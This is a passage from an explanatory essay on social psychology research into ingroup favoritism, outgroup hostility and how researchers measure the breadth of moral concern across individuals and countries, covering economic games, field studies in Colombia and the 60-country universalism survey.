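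The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi suspected a more practical motive, which he called bounded generalized reciprocity. In many groups, people who help one member expect that some member, not necessarily the same one, will help them later. This makes the reciprocity generalized, and it is bounded because the expectation applies only within the group. A member with a reputation for not helping may lose access to everyone's help, but refusing to help an outsider carries no such risk. People learn in real groups that helping insiders benefits them, and they bring the habit into the laboratory without having to calculate the benefit each time.

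*Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) uses the same idea to explain how groups form. Strangers who gain from helping each other seek each other out again, and people with a good reputation attract more partners. In this account, identifying with the group is likely a result of cooperation, whereas social identity theory treats it as a cause.

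Experimenters can test the two theories against each other by changing what a partner knows. If people favor their group out of pride, they should do so whether or not the partner knows which group they belong to. If they care about their reputation in the group, they should favor a fellow member mainly when that member knows they share a group. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested this in 2008 with a dictator game between members of made-up groups. Dictators gave more to their own group when both sides knew each other's group, but not when only the dictator knew.

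In Tajfel's original experiments, each boy also received whatever the other boys gave him, so he could hope that his own group would favor him in return. In 1993, David Karp and colleagues used the same procedure but told participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others did, and the favoritism disappeared. In 2000, Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari had people play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's choice before answering. First players cooperated about equally with partners from both groups, presumably because they could influence their partner directly and didn't have to rely on a shared group.

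Later, larger studies suggest this is only part of the explanation. In the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, favoritism remained even when only one side knew who belonged to which group. In the 42-nation study by Romano and colleagues, favoritism was about as strong in private, where no reputation was at stake, as in public.

A supporter of Yamagishi can reply that a nickname on a public website hardly gives someone a reputation among compatriots, or that people keep their habits even when nobody is watching. The second reply is plausible, but it means that people who no longer needed anyone's help might still favor their own group. In the 42 nations, expecting more from compatriots statistically accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.29 units of overall favoritism, or about a fifth if the two estimates are comparable. Most of the favoritism therefore has some other source, and simple attachment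 to one's own nation is an obvious candidate.

### Helping with and without harm

In a 1999 article, Brewer asked whether "ingroup love" has to come with "outgroup hate". Some of her evidence came from a survey she and Donald Campbell had conducted of 30 ethnic groups in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Nearly every group rated itself more honest and trustworthy than the others, but the groups with the highest opinion of themselves did not keep more distance from outsiders than the rest did. Brewer concluded that much discrimination happens because people reserve their trust and sympathy for insiders, not because they hate outsiders. She thought hatred requires something more, such as a feeling of threat or politicians who gain from stirring up fear.

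*Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, reports an experiment in Papua New Guinea that is among the evidence most often cited on the other side. The researchers recruited members of two indigenous groups and gave one player money to share with a second. A third player watched and could pay to punish the first for being stingy, with each unit spent costing the first player three. The researchers varied which players came from the same group.

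Punishers protected victims from their own group much more than they protected outsiders, whichever group the stingy player belonged to. When the victim was from their own group, they also punished a stingy outsider more than a stingy insider, which Choi and Bowles treat as an example of parochial altruism. This extra severity looks like hostility, but the experiment does not show that people will pay to hurt outsiders who have done nothing, because the outsider had first treated a member of the punisher's group badly. The weaker protection of outside victims is better evidence of neglect than of hostility.

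In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game to separate loyalty from hostility. Two groups of three people play, and each player receives 10 tokens. A player who keeps a token gets 2 units. If he puts it in the first pool, each member of his group, including himself, gains 1 unit. The second pool does the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group. Both pools cost him the same and help his group equally, so harming the other group is free. Anyone who wants outsiders to do even slightly worse should therefore choose the second pool over the first.

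Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. Talking with their group beforehand made them contribute more to that pool, but not to the harmful one. When Halevy, Ori Weisel and Bornstein had groups play repeatedly in 2012, players still preferred the harmless pool, even after an earlier round of conflict between the groups. This is the best laboratory evidence that favoring one's own group does not require ill will toward others.

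When the experimenters removed the harmless pool, many players contributed to the harmful one instead. They had no particular wish to hurt the other group, but they were willing to do so when it was the only way to help their own, which may harm outsiders as much as hostility would.

Weisel and Robert Böhm tried the game in 2015 with football fans and supporters of political parties. They too were reluctant to actively harm the other group, unless they objected to it on moral grounds. In a second version, players could help either their own group alone or both groups together. Greater enmity made players more likely to leave the other group out, though in the first version it had not made them more willing to harm it. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2015) likewise concludes that outgroup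 hate usually takes the form of not helping.

They also describe experiments in which Carsten De Dreu and colleagues had people inhale oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, before playing Halevy's game and others like it. Compared with a placebo, oxytocin increased trust and generosity within the group, but not the wish to harm outsiders. This fits the idea that helping one's own group and harming outsiders have separate motives, though findings from studies of inhaled oxytocin have often failed to replicate.

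### Two communities in Colombia

Unlike groups formed in a laboratory, the people Ross and Pisor studied had a history together. They lived in two poor rural communities in western Colombia, one on the coast and one inland in the rainforest. Both communities have an Afrocolombian majority and a smaller number of Emberá, an Indigenous people. Many residents had fled there from guerrillas and paramilitaries. The researchers asked nearly every adult whom they had spent time with in the past month and whom they had given food or money to. They then showed 93 people on the coast and 137 inland photographs of all the other adults in their community and had them play three games in private.

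In the giving game, each player received 15 or 20 coins of 1,000 pesos and could place any number of them on the photographs, including their own. In the taking game, each photograph had a 500-peso coin on it, which the player could leave or take. In the reduction game, a player could spend 1,000 pesos to take 4,000 from somebody else, and nobody received the money taken. On the coast, a player had at most 83,000 pesos at stake, more than a day and a half of median household income there.

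Each game measures a different attitude. A person might take a stranger's coin because he cares slightly more about himself than about the stranger, but reducing somebody's income requires ill will, at least if money is all that matters. A player should pay 1,000 to destroy 4,000 of another person's income only if the weight *w* he gives that income is below −1/4.

| | Coast | Inland |
|---|---|---|
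| Friendships | Mostly within each ethnic group | Mostly within each ethnic group |
| Real gifts of food and money | Emberá favored their own, Afrocolombians did not | Both favored their own |
| Giving game | Both favored their own | Both favored their own |
| Taking game | Emberá spared their own, Afrocolombians spared the Emberá at least as much as their own | Both took more from the other group |
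| Reduction game | No clear ethnic pattern | No clear ethnic pattern |

People favored their own group in giving in every community, but both groups exploited outsiders in only one. Most of the favoritism remained after Ross and Pisor accounted for kinship, marriage, wealth and hunger, so people were not just giving to relatives of the same ethnicity. Paying to hurt others was rare. More than half of the players in each community spent nothing on it, and on average players used 16% of their coins this way on the coast and 9% inland. Because players did this so little, the study could easily have missed a weak ethnic pattern, but it does rule out widespread hostility of this kind.

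The difference between the two communities is surprising because in both, Afrocolombian households owned about 3.7 times as much as Emberá households. On the coast, everyone could see the inequality because the Emberá lived beside a landfill after being driven from place to place. One Afrocolombian player said they had left coins for "the Indigenous, the sick, and people of old age". Inland, many other Emberá lived on a nearby self-governing reserve and did fairly well, partly by selling jewelry. Afrocolombians often assumed that their own Emberá neighbors were just as comfortable, and turned down their requests for food. Some Emberá players said they had taken coins from people who never helped when asked.

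Ross and Pisor argue that both communities followed the same rule, to take from those who can afford it and spare those in need, but disagreed about who was in need. This would explain how people with similar values can be generous to an outgroup in one place and exploit it in another. It also suggests that correcting a false belief about a group might do as much as preaching tolerance.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Ross and Pisor compared only two communities, which also differed in other ways. The Emberá were 9% of the population in the coastal district and Afrocolombians 84%, while inland the Emberá were 34% and Afrocolombians 14%. Theories based on threat also predict more friction where a rival group is large, although Ross and Pisor saw little direct competition for resources in either place. They learned what inland Afrocolombians believed about Emberá wealth mainly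 from informal conversations. They plan to measure such beliefs person by person, which would be a better test because people differed a lot within each community. Even inland, a substantial share of Afrocolombians left more coins for the Emberá than for their own group.

### What turns neglect into hostility?

If generosity toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders evolved together, people should be willing to pay to attack outsiders who have not provoked them, and the most generous insiders should be among the most hostile to outsiders. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found mostly negative results on the first prediction and mixed results on the second. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, also calls the evidence mixed. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, add that how much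 hostility researchers find depends partly on their expectations and study designs. A game that offers no harmless way to help one's own side will produce more apparent hostility than Halevy's, which offers one.

Even if favoritism does not produce hostility, it can make a hostile group more dangerous and worsen a conflict that has already begun. *Intergroup conflict*, a 2022 overview of research on humans and other animals, describes evidence that chimpanzees groom each other and share food before confronting a neighboring group, and that these bonds help them fight together. Among humans, solidarity within a group can support attacks on another.

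Rivalry seems to have a more direct effect. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 male football fans could accept a proposed division of money or reject it, leaving both sides with nothing. They rejected unfair offers least often from supporters of their own club and most often from supporters of a hostile one, though each rejection cost them money. In Bosnia, Slack and Doyon (2001) found more violence by civilians where Serbs and Muslims were similar in number, and where the Muslim population was growing relative to the Serb one. Shared interests can have the opposite effect. Saumitra Jha reported in 2013 that India's medieval trading ports, where Hindus and Muslims had long profited from each other's business, were about five times less prone to religious riots between 1850 and 1950 than comparable towns, despite being more religiously mixed.

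In the contests behind the nasty neighbor effect, people compete harder with compatriots than with outsiders, so competition does not always turn people against outsiders in particular. Conflict does not always make people more generous to their own side, either. For *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace collected donations in Belfast before, during and after riots between Catholics and Protestants. During the riots, people gave less to schools on both sides and to a neutral charity. This finding fits poorly with Choi and Bowles's model, in which war makes generosity within the group worthwhile.

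Games played for small sums can't rule out the kind of hatred behind the Rwandan genocide, in which Hutu militias killed several hundred thousand people in a few months. But studying only such cases would make hostility seem more common than it is. James Fearon and David Laitin pointed out in 1996 that researchers pay most attention to groups that fight, while most neighboring ethnic groups live together without much violence.

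The evidence therefore supports Brewer more than Sumner. People often give outsiders less without wishing them harm, even when the groups have no quarrel. Hostility is less common and depends more on threat, rivalry or a belief that the others deserve it. The evidence doesn't show whether a ruler with nothing to fear would lose such motives, but he could do great harm without them. The players who could help their own group only by hurting the other one did so.

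## How do researchers measure the breadth of moral concern?

Researchers measure how far a person's moral concern extends by asking about many targets, mostly in questionnaires. A game with one compatriot and one foreigner shows how a player treats those two people, but not whether the player cares about refugees, chickens or coral reefs. The same person's concern can look broad on an open rating, where every target can score high, and narrow on a measure that divides a fixed budget among the targets.

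### Thirty targets and four rings

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, turned the image of the moral circle into a questionnaire called the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of 30 targets in one of four areas:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for targets that deserve the "highest level of moral concern and standing". The participant feels personally responsible for their treatment.
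- The outer circle (2 points) is for targets that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- The fringes (1 point) are for targets that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation.
- Outside the moral boundary (0 points), concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The points add up to a score between 0 and 90. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44.2, with a standard deviation of 12.3. They gave the ten categories these average scores, out of a possible 9:

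| Category | Targets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Parent, friend, partner | 8.9 |
| Ingroup | Fellow citizen, neighbor, co-worker | 6.4 |
| Revered people | President, soldier, charity worker | 5.4 |
| Stigmatized people | Gay person, mentally disabled person, refugee | 5.4 |
| Outgroup | Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.5 |
| More sentient animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.9 |
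| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.5 |
| Less sentient animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.6 |
| Plants | Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.5 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.1 |

Six of the 30 targets are plants or landscapes. These fit the definition of moral concern badly, because a canyon, for example, has no interests to take into account. Someone who put every human and animal in the inner circle and all the plants and landscapes outside would score only 72.

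### Dividing a thousand dollars

*Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021) introduced a measure in which giving more to one person means giving less to another. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) used a version of it to survey about 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable local sum, and had to split all of it between two other people with the same standard of living.

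The first two questions each paired a random stranger from the respondent's own country with a recipient closer to the respondent. The survey picked the two closer recipients at random from a list of five: a relative, a friend, a neighbor, someone of the same religion and someone of the same ethnicity. A third question paired a stranger from the respondent's country with a stranger from anywhere in the world.

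Domestic universalism is the average percentage that went to the stranger in the first two questions. Foreign universalism is the percentage that went to the person from anywhere in the world. The overall score is the average of the two:

universalism = (domestic universalism + foreign universalism) / 2

A score of 0 means the closer person always got everything. The most universalist score is 50, not 100, because a universalist treats both recipients equally.

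Cappelen and colleagues also show how to infer, from the way someone splits money, the weight *w* they give to the more distant person relative to the closer one. Suppose the benefit of receiving an amount is its logarithm, so that extra money matters less the more a person already has. A respondent then chooses the more distant person's share *s* to maximize ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln(*s*). The best choice is *s* = *w*/(1 + *w*), so *w* = *s*/(1 − *s*). Someone who gives the more distant person a quarter of the money has a *w* of one third.

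The exact weight depends on the choice of a logarithm. If the value of an extra dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square of the amount, the same split implies a *w* of one ninth. If an extra dollar is always worth the same, anyone with a *w* below 1 should give the stranger nothing. The splits are therefore better for ranking people by how much they care than for calculating exact weights.

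The scores also don't measure how much someone cares overall. A person who cares deeply about everyone and a person who hardly cares about anyone can both score 50. Enke and colleagues intended this. They describe universalism as "a more uniform allocation of a given altruism, or trust 'budget,'" in a passage quoted in Boyer Kassem and Duchene's *How to properly measure moral universalism*.

In 2019, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, from immediate family through friends, compatriots and all people to all mammals, all living things and everything in existence. The researchers told participants to treat the categories as separate, so that units for extended family did not also go to immediate family. Adding up the units on either side of a boundary, such as the one between humans and other beings, gives a score.

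The meaning of a moral unit is unclear. Someone who gives 20 units to an immediate family of four and 20 to all the strangers on Earth may mean that the two categories matter equally, or that each relative matters about two billion times as much as each stranger.

### Closeness and trust

The psychologist Sam McFarland and colleagues published the Identification With All Humanity scale in 2012. It has nine questions, such as how close people feel to a group, how often they call it "we" and how much they want to help its members in need. Participants answer each question from 1 to 5 for their community, their country and people all over the world. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* explains that the raw score is the sum of the nine answers about people all over the world, so it ranges from 9 to 45. Some researchers use the average instead.

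Some people feel close to every group, from their neighbors to humanity as a whole. To separate this general warmth from a special attachment to humanity, researchers also calculate a "pure" score, as in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*. They predict each person's score for humanity from her answers about the other groups, then subtract the prediction from her actual score. For example, a woman may average 3.6 for humanity when people equally attached to their community and country typically average 3.9. Her pure score is −0.3 before the researchers convert it to standard deviations, which means she likes humanity, but less than her attachment to the other groups would predict.

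The first four questions mostly measure a bond with humanity, and the last four measure concern for it. Only the last four come close to measuring moral concern, since people can feel they have little in common with foreigners and still want to help them. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* likewise treats identification with humanity as an emotional disposition, not a moral view.

Political scientists use a related measure called the radius of trust. World Values Survey respondents rate their trust in their family, neighbors and acquaintances, and in people they have just met, people of another religion and people of another nationality. Cappelen and colleagues define the radius as trust in outgroups minus trust in ingroups. If someone averages 3.5 out of 4 for the first three groups and 2.5 for the last three, the difference is −1, and a difference closer to zero means a wider radius.

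In 2011, Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel used these questions to estimate how broadly people in each country interpret "most people" when surveys ask whether most people can be trusted. Respondents may imagine anyone from their own neighbors to the whole world. The researchers checked whether answers within each country were more closely related to trust in outgroups or to trust in ingroups. If the link to outgroup trust was stronger, they took "most people" to have a wide radius in that country. The method gives a figure for each country but not for individual respondents.

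Trust is also different from concern, since people may share more with partners they trust less, as Bader and Keuschnigg found.

### One respondent, two results

Marta, a hypothetical retired postal worker, fills in the Moral Expansiveness Scale. She gives the ten categories in the table above, from top to bottom, 9, 9, 7, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2 points. Her total of 70 is about two standard deviations above the average in the first American study, so her moral concern looks unusually broad.

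Then an interviewer asks her to divide money:

| Closer person | Stranger | Where Marta puts them on the scale | How she divides $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compatriot | Both in the inner circle | $900 and $100 |
| Neighbor | Compatriot | Both in the inner circle | $700 and $300 |
| Compatriot | Foreigner | Both in the inner circle | $800 and $200 |

Her domestic universalism is 20, the average of 10 and 30. Her foreign universalism and overall score are also 20. Even the least universalist countries in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues averaged about 26, so Marta's moral concern now looks unusually narrow.

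Marta's answers are consistent. She thinks she has a duty to all these people, but she cannot show on the scale that she feels a stronger duty to her relatives. The money task measures only the difference in her concern for them. With the logarithm, her splits imply that she gives a compatriot one ninth of the weight she gives a relative, and a foreigner a quarter of the weight she gives a compatriot. If the two fractions multiply, a foreigner has 1/36 of a relative's weight, which is very small but above zero.

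Her brother Pavel places all 30 targets in the fringes and divides the money equally every time. He scores 30 on the scale, well below average, and 50 for universalism, the highest score. The two measures therefore rank the siblings in opposite order. The money task resembles the choice of a mother with one bowl of food, while the open rating is closer to asking what she would do with a second bowl.

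### How far concern reaches and how steeply it falls

People with the same score on a single measure can still differ in important ways. Suppose one person puts 15 targets in the inner circle and 15 outside the moral boundary, while another puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 in the fringes. Both score 45. The first cares a great deal about half of the targets and not at all about the rest, whereas the second cares at least a little about all of them, so only the second would have a reason to help every target if helping required almost no sacrifice.

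A single score combines how many targets receive any concern with how much each receives. Reporting the number of targets above zero separately from how quickly the points fall would be more informative. The money task has the same problem. Someone who gives 50% to strangers at home and nothing to foreigners gets an overall score of 25, as does someone who gives 25% to each. These are different attitudes, and the correlation between domestic and foreign universalism was only 0.32.

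A zero on any of these measures could reflect either indifference or ill will. Hruschka and Henrich cite a study of 186 small-scale societies in which hostility toward other ethnic groups was uncorrelated with attachment to one's own.

### How good are the scores?

Psychologists usually check first whether people answer a scale's items consistently. They measure this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1 and should be at least about 0.7. The Moral Expansiveness Scale scored 0.92 in the first study, and again when Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave it to 6,665 people recruited through 41 universities.

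An alpha of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because a long scale can reach it even when its items are weakly correlated. If *n* items have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is about *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With 30 items, an average correlation of only 0.28 is enough for 0.92. In the first American study, concern for human outgroups was only weakly related to concern for the environment, with a correlation of 0.15 that could easily be due to chance.

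In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) cut the scale to ten targets, one from each category. The short version's internal consistency (alpha) was 0.84 in that paper, but 0.58 and 0.76 in two studies reported in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*.

When 307 people retook the short form after five weeks, their two scores correlated at 0.61. If the full scale is no more stable than that, Marta's score of 70 would probably fall to about 60 on a second attempt, because part of such a high score is usually luck or mood. Identification with humanity can also shift. *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* describes an experiment in which people looked at a picture of the Earth and wrote about what it means to be human. They then scored higher on some of McFarland's items than a control group.

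Average scores also differ between studies for no obvious reason. Crimston and colleagues gave the same version of the full scale to two groups of Americans from the same recruitment website. The first group averaged 44.2 and the second 54.1, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is far too large to be due to chance. Compared with the second group, Marta would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average.

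Most of the evidence that the Moral Expansiveness Scale predicts behavior comes from hypothetical choices. People with higher scores said they would be more willing to donate a kidney or part of an inheritance, and to die to save others from a dictator, even when the others were ants or redwoods. The scale predicted willingness to die for nonhuman targets better than identification with humanity did, but identification with humanity was a slightly better predictor for each human group.

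Crimston and colleagues tested the scale against only one real behavior. They invited 89 Australian students to write a letter supporting a campaign for the legal rights of a chimpanzee named Tommy. The odds of writing rose by 6% with each extra point on the scale, so ten extra points would raise them by about 80%. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost no effect to 11% per point, and writing a letter on behalf of a chimpanzee is weak evidence of concern for foreigners.

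The money task has better evidence. According to Cappelen and colleagues, earlier work in the United States found that people's hypothetical splits were strongly correlated with their splits of real money. Enke and colleagues also found that universalists donate less money locally and more globally, as expected if universalism is about how people divide their generosity. In the 60-country survey, people who split the money equally were 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than those who gave strangers nothing. The difference is small, but helping also depends on how generous people are overall and whether they meet anyone who needs help.

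People might exaggerate their concern to look good. Scores on the short form correlated only 0.09 with a standard test of the tendency to give flattering answers. But the test asks about things like admitting mistakes, so it could miss people who exaggerate only their concern for refugees or animals. Cappelen and colleagues think telephone interviews reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but acknowledge they can't rule out differences between countries.

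It is harder to tell whether a score means the same thing everywhere. Answers to McFarland's questions usually separate into two factors, bond and concern, but in *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* the Chinese answers fitted a single factor well. Chinese participants may therefore not separate feeling close to humanity from wanting to help it, so an average that combines the two could mean something different in China than elsewhere.

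For the money task, Cappelen and colleagues had professionals translate the questions into 70 languages and tested them in Brazil, Spain, Tanzania and Turkey. The link between people's choices in the task and helping strangers was almost equally strong in richer and poorer countries, which suggests that people in poorer countries were not answering at random. But respondents may interpret the choice differently. Where relatives are the only safety net, giving them more may feel like repaying a debt, even if respondents are told that both recipients live equally well.

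### Are the circles nested?

If everyone's concern spread outward in the same order, researchers could infer the other categories a person includes from the most distant one. Ten categories would then produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of inclusion.

Even the average scores depart from the usual order, in which all humans rank above any animal. Americans in the 2018 study gave a murderer 0.71 points out of 3, compared with 1.28 for a fish and 1.08 for an apple tree. Some of them may have meant only that a murderer deserves punishment, not that his pain counts for less than a fish's. Crimston and colleagues raise this possibility, but the scale cannot distinguish between the two meanings.

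Some people also rank innocent people below nature. Kirkland and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Joshua Rottman and others in which some people gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to human outgroups. Kirkland and colleagues suspect that the picture of concentric circles leads participants to rate targets relative to each other.

Researchers may make moral circles look more orderly by removing or changing answers that don't fit. Crimston and colleagues excluded participants who rated villains above their family or ingroup, reasoning that they weren't taking the task seriously. They also excluded people who were more willing to die for prisoners than for people from their hometown. Some of these participants were surely clicking at random, but others, such as someone who works as a prison chaplain, might have answered sincerely.

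In 11% of the decisions in the 60-country survey, respondents gave more to the distant person than to the closer one. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who did this most consistently. Most commonly, these respondents had given everything to the more distant person each time, and after the correction they were recorded as giving that person nothing.

The researchers had a good reason for the correction. Among people who gave strangers up to half of the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger recently. Among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped one, as would happen if respondents or interviewers had mixed up the two recipients. But the correction probably also reversed the answers of some people who really do favor outsiders. Nearly all the main results were similar without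 it.

Because concern isn't always nested, a high total doesn't guarantee that someone cares about all people. Someone could leave foreigners, political opponents, people of other religions and the villains outside the moral boundary and put everything else in the inner circle. That person would score 72, the same as someone who put every human and animal in the inner circle but left plants and landscapes outside the boundary.

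## How much does concern for strangers and foreigners differ between countries?

In 2020 and 2021, Cappelen and colleagues asked people in 60 countries to split an imaginary $1,000 between someone closer to them and someone more distant. In every country, the closer person received more on average. Overall, the closer person received about $630 and the more distant one about $370. If the benefit of money is proportional to its logarithm, this split implies that respondents gave the more distant person's benefit a weight *w* of just under 0.6 relative to the closer person's.

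Respondents favored relatives most in 55 of the countries. They favored friends and neighbors more than people of their own religion or ethnicity, presumably because they had never met most of the people who shared their religion or ethnicity. They hadn't met most of their compatriots either, yet when they divided a sum between a compatriot and a foreigner, they gave the foreigner only 37.5%.

About 27% of respondents split the money equally overall, and 60% gave the closer person more but not everything. Another 6% gave the closer person everything each time.

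Half of the respondents instead said how they would split the money if they did what they thought was morally right. Their answers differed from the other half's by only 0.6 percentage points, so people who favor those close to them mostly seem to think they should. Some of these respondents also had to assume that both recipients were equally good people. This made no clear difference, which suggests that thinking badly of strangers was not why people favored their friends.

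### From China to Ethiopia

In China, India and Israel, the more distant person received about 26% of the money, compared with 46% in Ethiopia. Universalism was generally high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and lower in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. Uganda was an exception within sub-Saharan Africa, with the fifth-lowest score of all the countries.

Richer countries scored slightly lower on universalism (a correlation of −0.24, which could be due to chance), although some cultural psychologists had expected their people to be unusually universalist. National income was unrelated to how people divided money between compatriots and foreigners. But in richer countries, people favored their friends, relatives and neighbors over other compatriots somewhat more.

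An equal split is also the easiest answer for someone who wants to finish a phone interview quickly, and half of all answers were equal splits. If people in poor countries gave more hurried answers, those countries would look more universalist than they are. But people in countries with higher scores were also more likely to say they had recently helped a stranger (a correlation of 0.36), which haste alone would not explain.

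The gap of 20 points between China and Ethiopia is large, but people within a country differ a lot too. Country accounts for 8.4% of the variance in universalism. From the figures that Cappelen and colleagues report, the standard deviation comes to about 4 points between countries and 14 within them. If scores followed bell curves, a random Ethiopian would score higher than a random Chinese person about 85 times in 100. For two countries picked at random, someone from the more universalist one would score higher only about 59 times in 100. (These figures are rough, because so many people score exactly 50.)

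Even if half of the variation within countries were noise, country would account for only about 15% of the remaining variation, so we could infer little from a ruler's nationality about how he divides his concern.

Age, sex and religion are even weaker predictors of how universalist a person is. Men gave the more distant person 2.1 percentage points less than women did, and people above their country's median age gave 1.9 points less than younger people. Members of a religious denomination gave 1.2 points less than others, and this difference was largest in rich Western countries. In those countries, graduates and people in big cities were more universalist than others, but in poorer countries they were less so.

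More universalist countries also have a wider radius of trust (a correlation of 0.41, or 0.64 after controlling for national income). This may be because people trust outsiders more where outsiders treat them better, or because people who trust strangers are more willing to give them money. National averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Students in 36 countries

Using the Moral Expansiveness Scale, Kirkland and colleagues found smaller differences between countries. Their participants came from universities in 36 countries, counting the United Kingdom as one. The average score was 45.9 out of 90, and country accounted for only about 4% of the variance. But participants were under 22 on average, and students in different countries are probably more alike than older people are, so the study may understate the differences between whole populations.

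Within countries, people who trusted others more had larger moral circles. People had smaller ones if they thought society was losing its shared standards or that the gap between rich and poor was wide. All these links were weak. The expected difference in moral circle size would be about five points at most, even between people who completely distrust others and people who completely trust them.

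Kirkland and colleagues suggest that a wide wealth gap reduces trust, and that lower trust narrows moral concern. Their data fit this explanation, but they acknowledge that wide moral concern could instead make people more willing to trust.

The links found within countries did not clearly hold between countries. The estimated link between trust and larger moral circles across countries is small and could easily be due to chance, although Kirkland and colleagues say the two go together at both levels. In countries where people saw a wider wealth gap, average scores were, if anything, higher. Scores had no significant link with actual income inequality, national wealth, democracy or murder rates, although 41 samples are too few to rule out moderate effects. The analysis used only total scores, so it can't show whether trusting people scored higher because they cared more about foreigners or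 about trees.

### World citizens with money at stake

Participants in these two studies could express concern without giving up any money. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studied about 11,000 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States as they made decisions with real money, though only about a dollar at a time. It sorted them into groups with low, medium and high "global consciousness" based on questionnaires about identification with humanity, concern for people abroad and openness to other cultures.

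In one experiment, participants divided money between themselves and an environmental charity, either in their own country or in New Zealand. In another, they played a prisoner's dilemma with a compatriot or a foreigner. These are the average shares they gave away:

| Recipient | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity at home | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| Charity abroad | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| Compatriot | 51% | 53% | 59% |
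| Foreigner | 45% | 48% | 56% |

People with high scores gave more to foreigners without giving less to compatriots, which a fixed-budget measure could not have shown. They also earned less from the games than people with low scores, so they acted on their answers even when it lost them money.

The effects were small. Group accounted for about 3% of the variance in gifts to foreigners and less than 1% of the variance in favoritism. When the researchers measured global consciousness and ran a prisoner's dilemma three months later, high scorers again favored compatriots less, but they no longer gave significantly more to either partner. Only about a quarter of the original participants returned.

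In a final game, people could keep their points, put them in a local account that doubled them, or put them in a world account that tripled them. High scorers put 37% of their points in the world account, and low scorers put in 30%. All three groups put more in the world account than in the local one, but this may be because the world account multiplied points by more.

### Families, churches and rice fields

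Differences in how populations treat outsiders can develop within a few generations. Hruschka and Henrich describe the Iban of Borneo, who in the nineteenth century hunted the heads of neighboring peoples but considered it a grave crime to kill one of their own. Colonial and later governments banned headhunting, and many Iban now work for wages beside members of groups they once fought. Genes could not have changed much in that time.

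One explanation for the differences is kinship. Benjamin Enke, one of the economists behind the 60-country survey, argued in 2019 that societies with tight extended families encourage loyalty to relatives because people there work and trade mostly with kin. In the same year, Jonathan Schulz and colleagues argued that the medieval Western Church made Europeans more impartial by breaking up such families, partly by forbidding cousins to marry. Others have made a similar argument about irrigation, because rice farmers who share canals depend on their neighbors more than farmers who rely on rain.

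Cappelen and colleagues tested these ideas by correlating universalism with features of each country:

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | After allowing for national income |
|---|---|---|
| Historically tight kinship | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Historical use of irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |

All of the correlations have the expected sign, but the one with historical kinship could be due to chance when income isn't controlled for. The share of Christians is a poor test of the theory about the medieval Church, because that Church never controlled marriage in Zambia or the Philippines. Ethiopia, the most universalist country, has an ancient church of its own. Countries that are close together tend to share crops, religions and family customs, so the 60 countries provide far fewer than 60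 independent tests.

Romano and colleagues found no significant link between national parochialism and either kinship or historical exposure to the Western Church. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because their game did not involve relatives. But the finding does suggest that weaker family ties don't necessarily make people more generous to foreigners.

### Security and disease

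Hruschka and Henrich favor another explanation, material security. People who can rely on courts, hospitals and pensions depend less on relatives and friends. Without such institutions, a man who refuses to find his cousin a job may have nobody to turn to when his own crops fail.

A rival theory is that infectious disease leads to ingroup favoritism. If outsiders carry unfamiliar diseases, people in places with many infections may have evolved or learned to avoid them and rely on their own group. Poor government and infectious disease often occur together, so either could seem to cause favoritism when the other is the real cause.

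*Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) compared two explanations for in-group favoritism, ineffective government and disease, in 122 countries. People favored their own groups less where government was more effective, even after the researchers accounted for disease and world region. Disease had no consistent link with favoritism once they accounted for government effectiveness, and little or no link among countries in the same region. The researchers concluded that people respond to whether institutions meet their basic needs, not to disease in particular.

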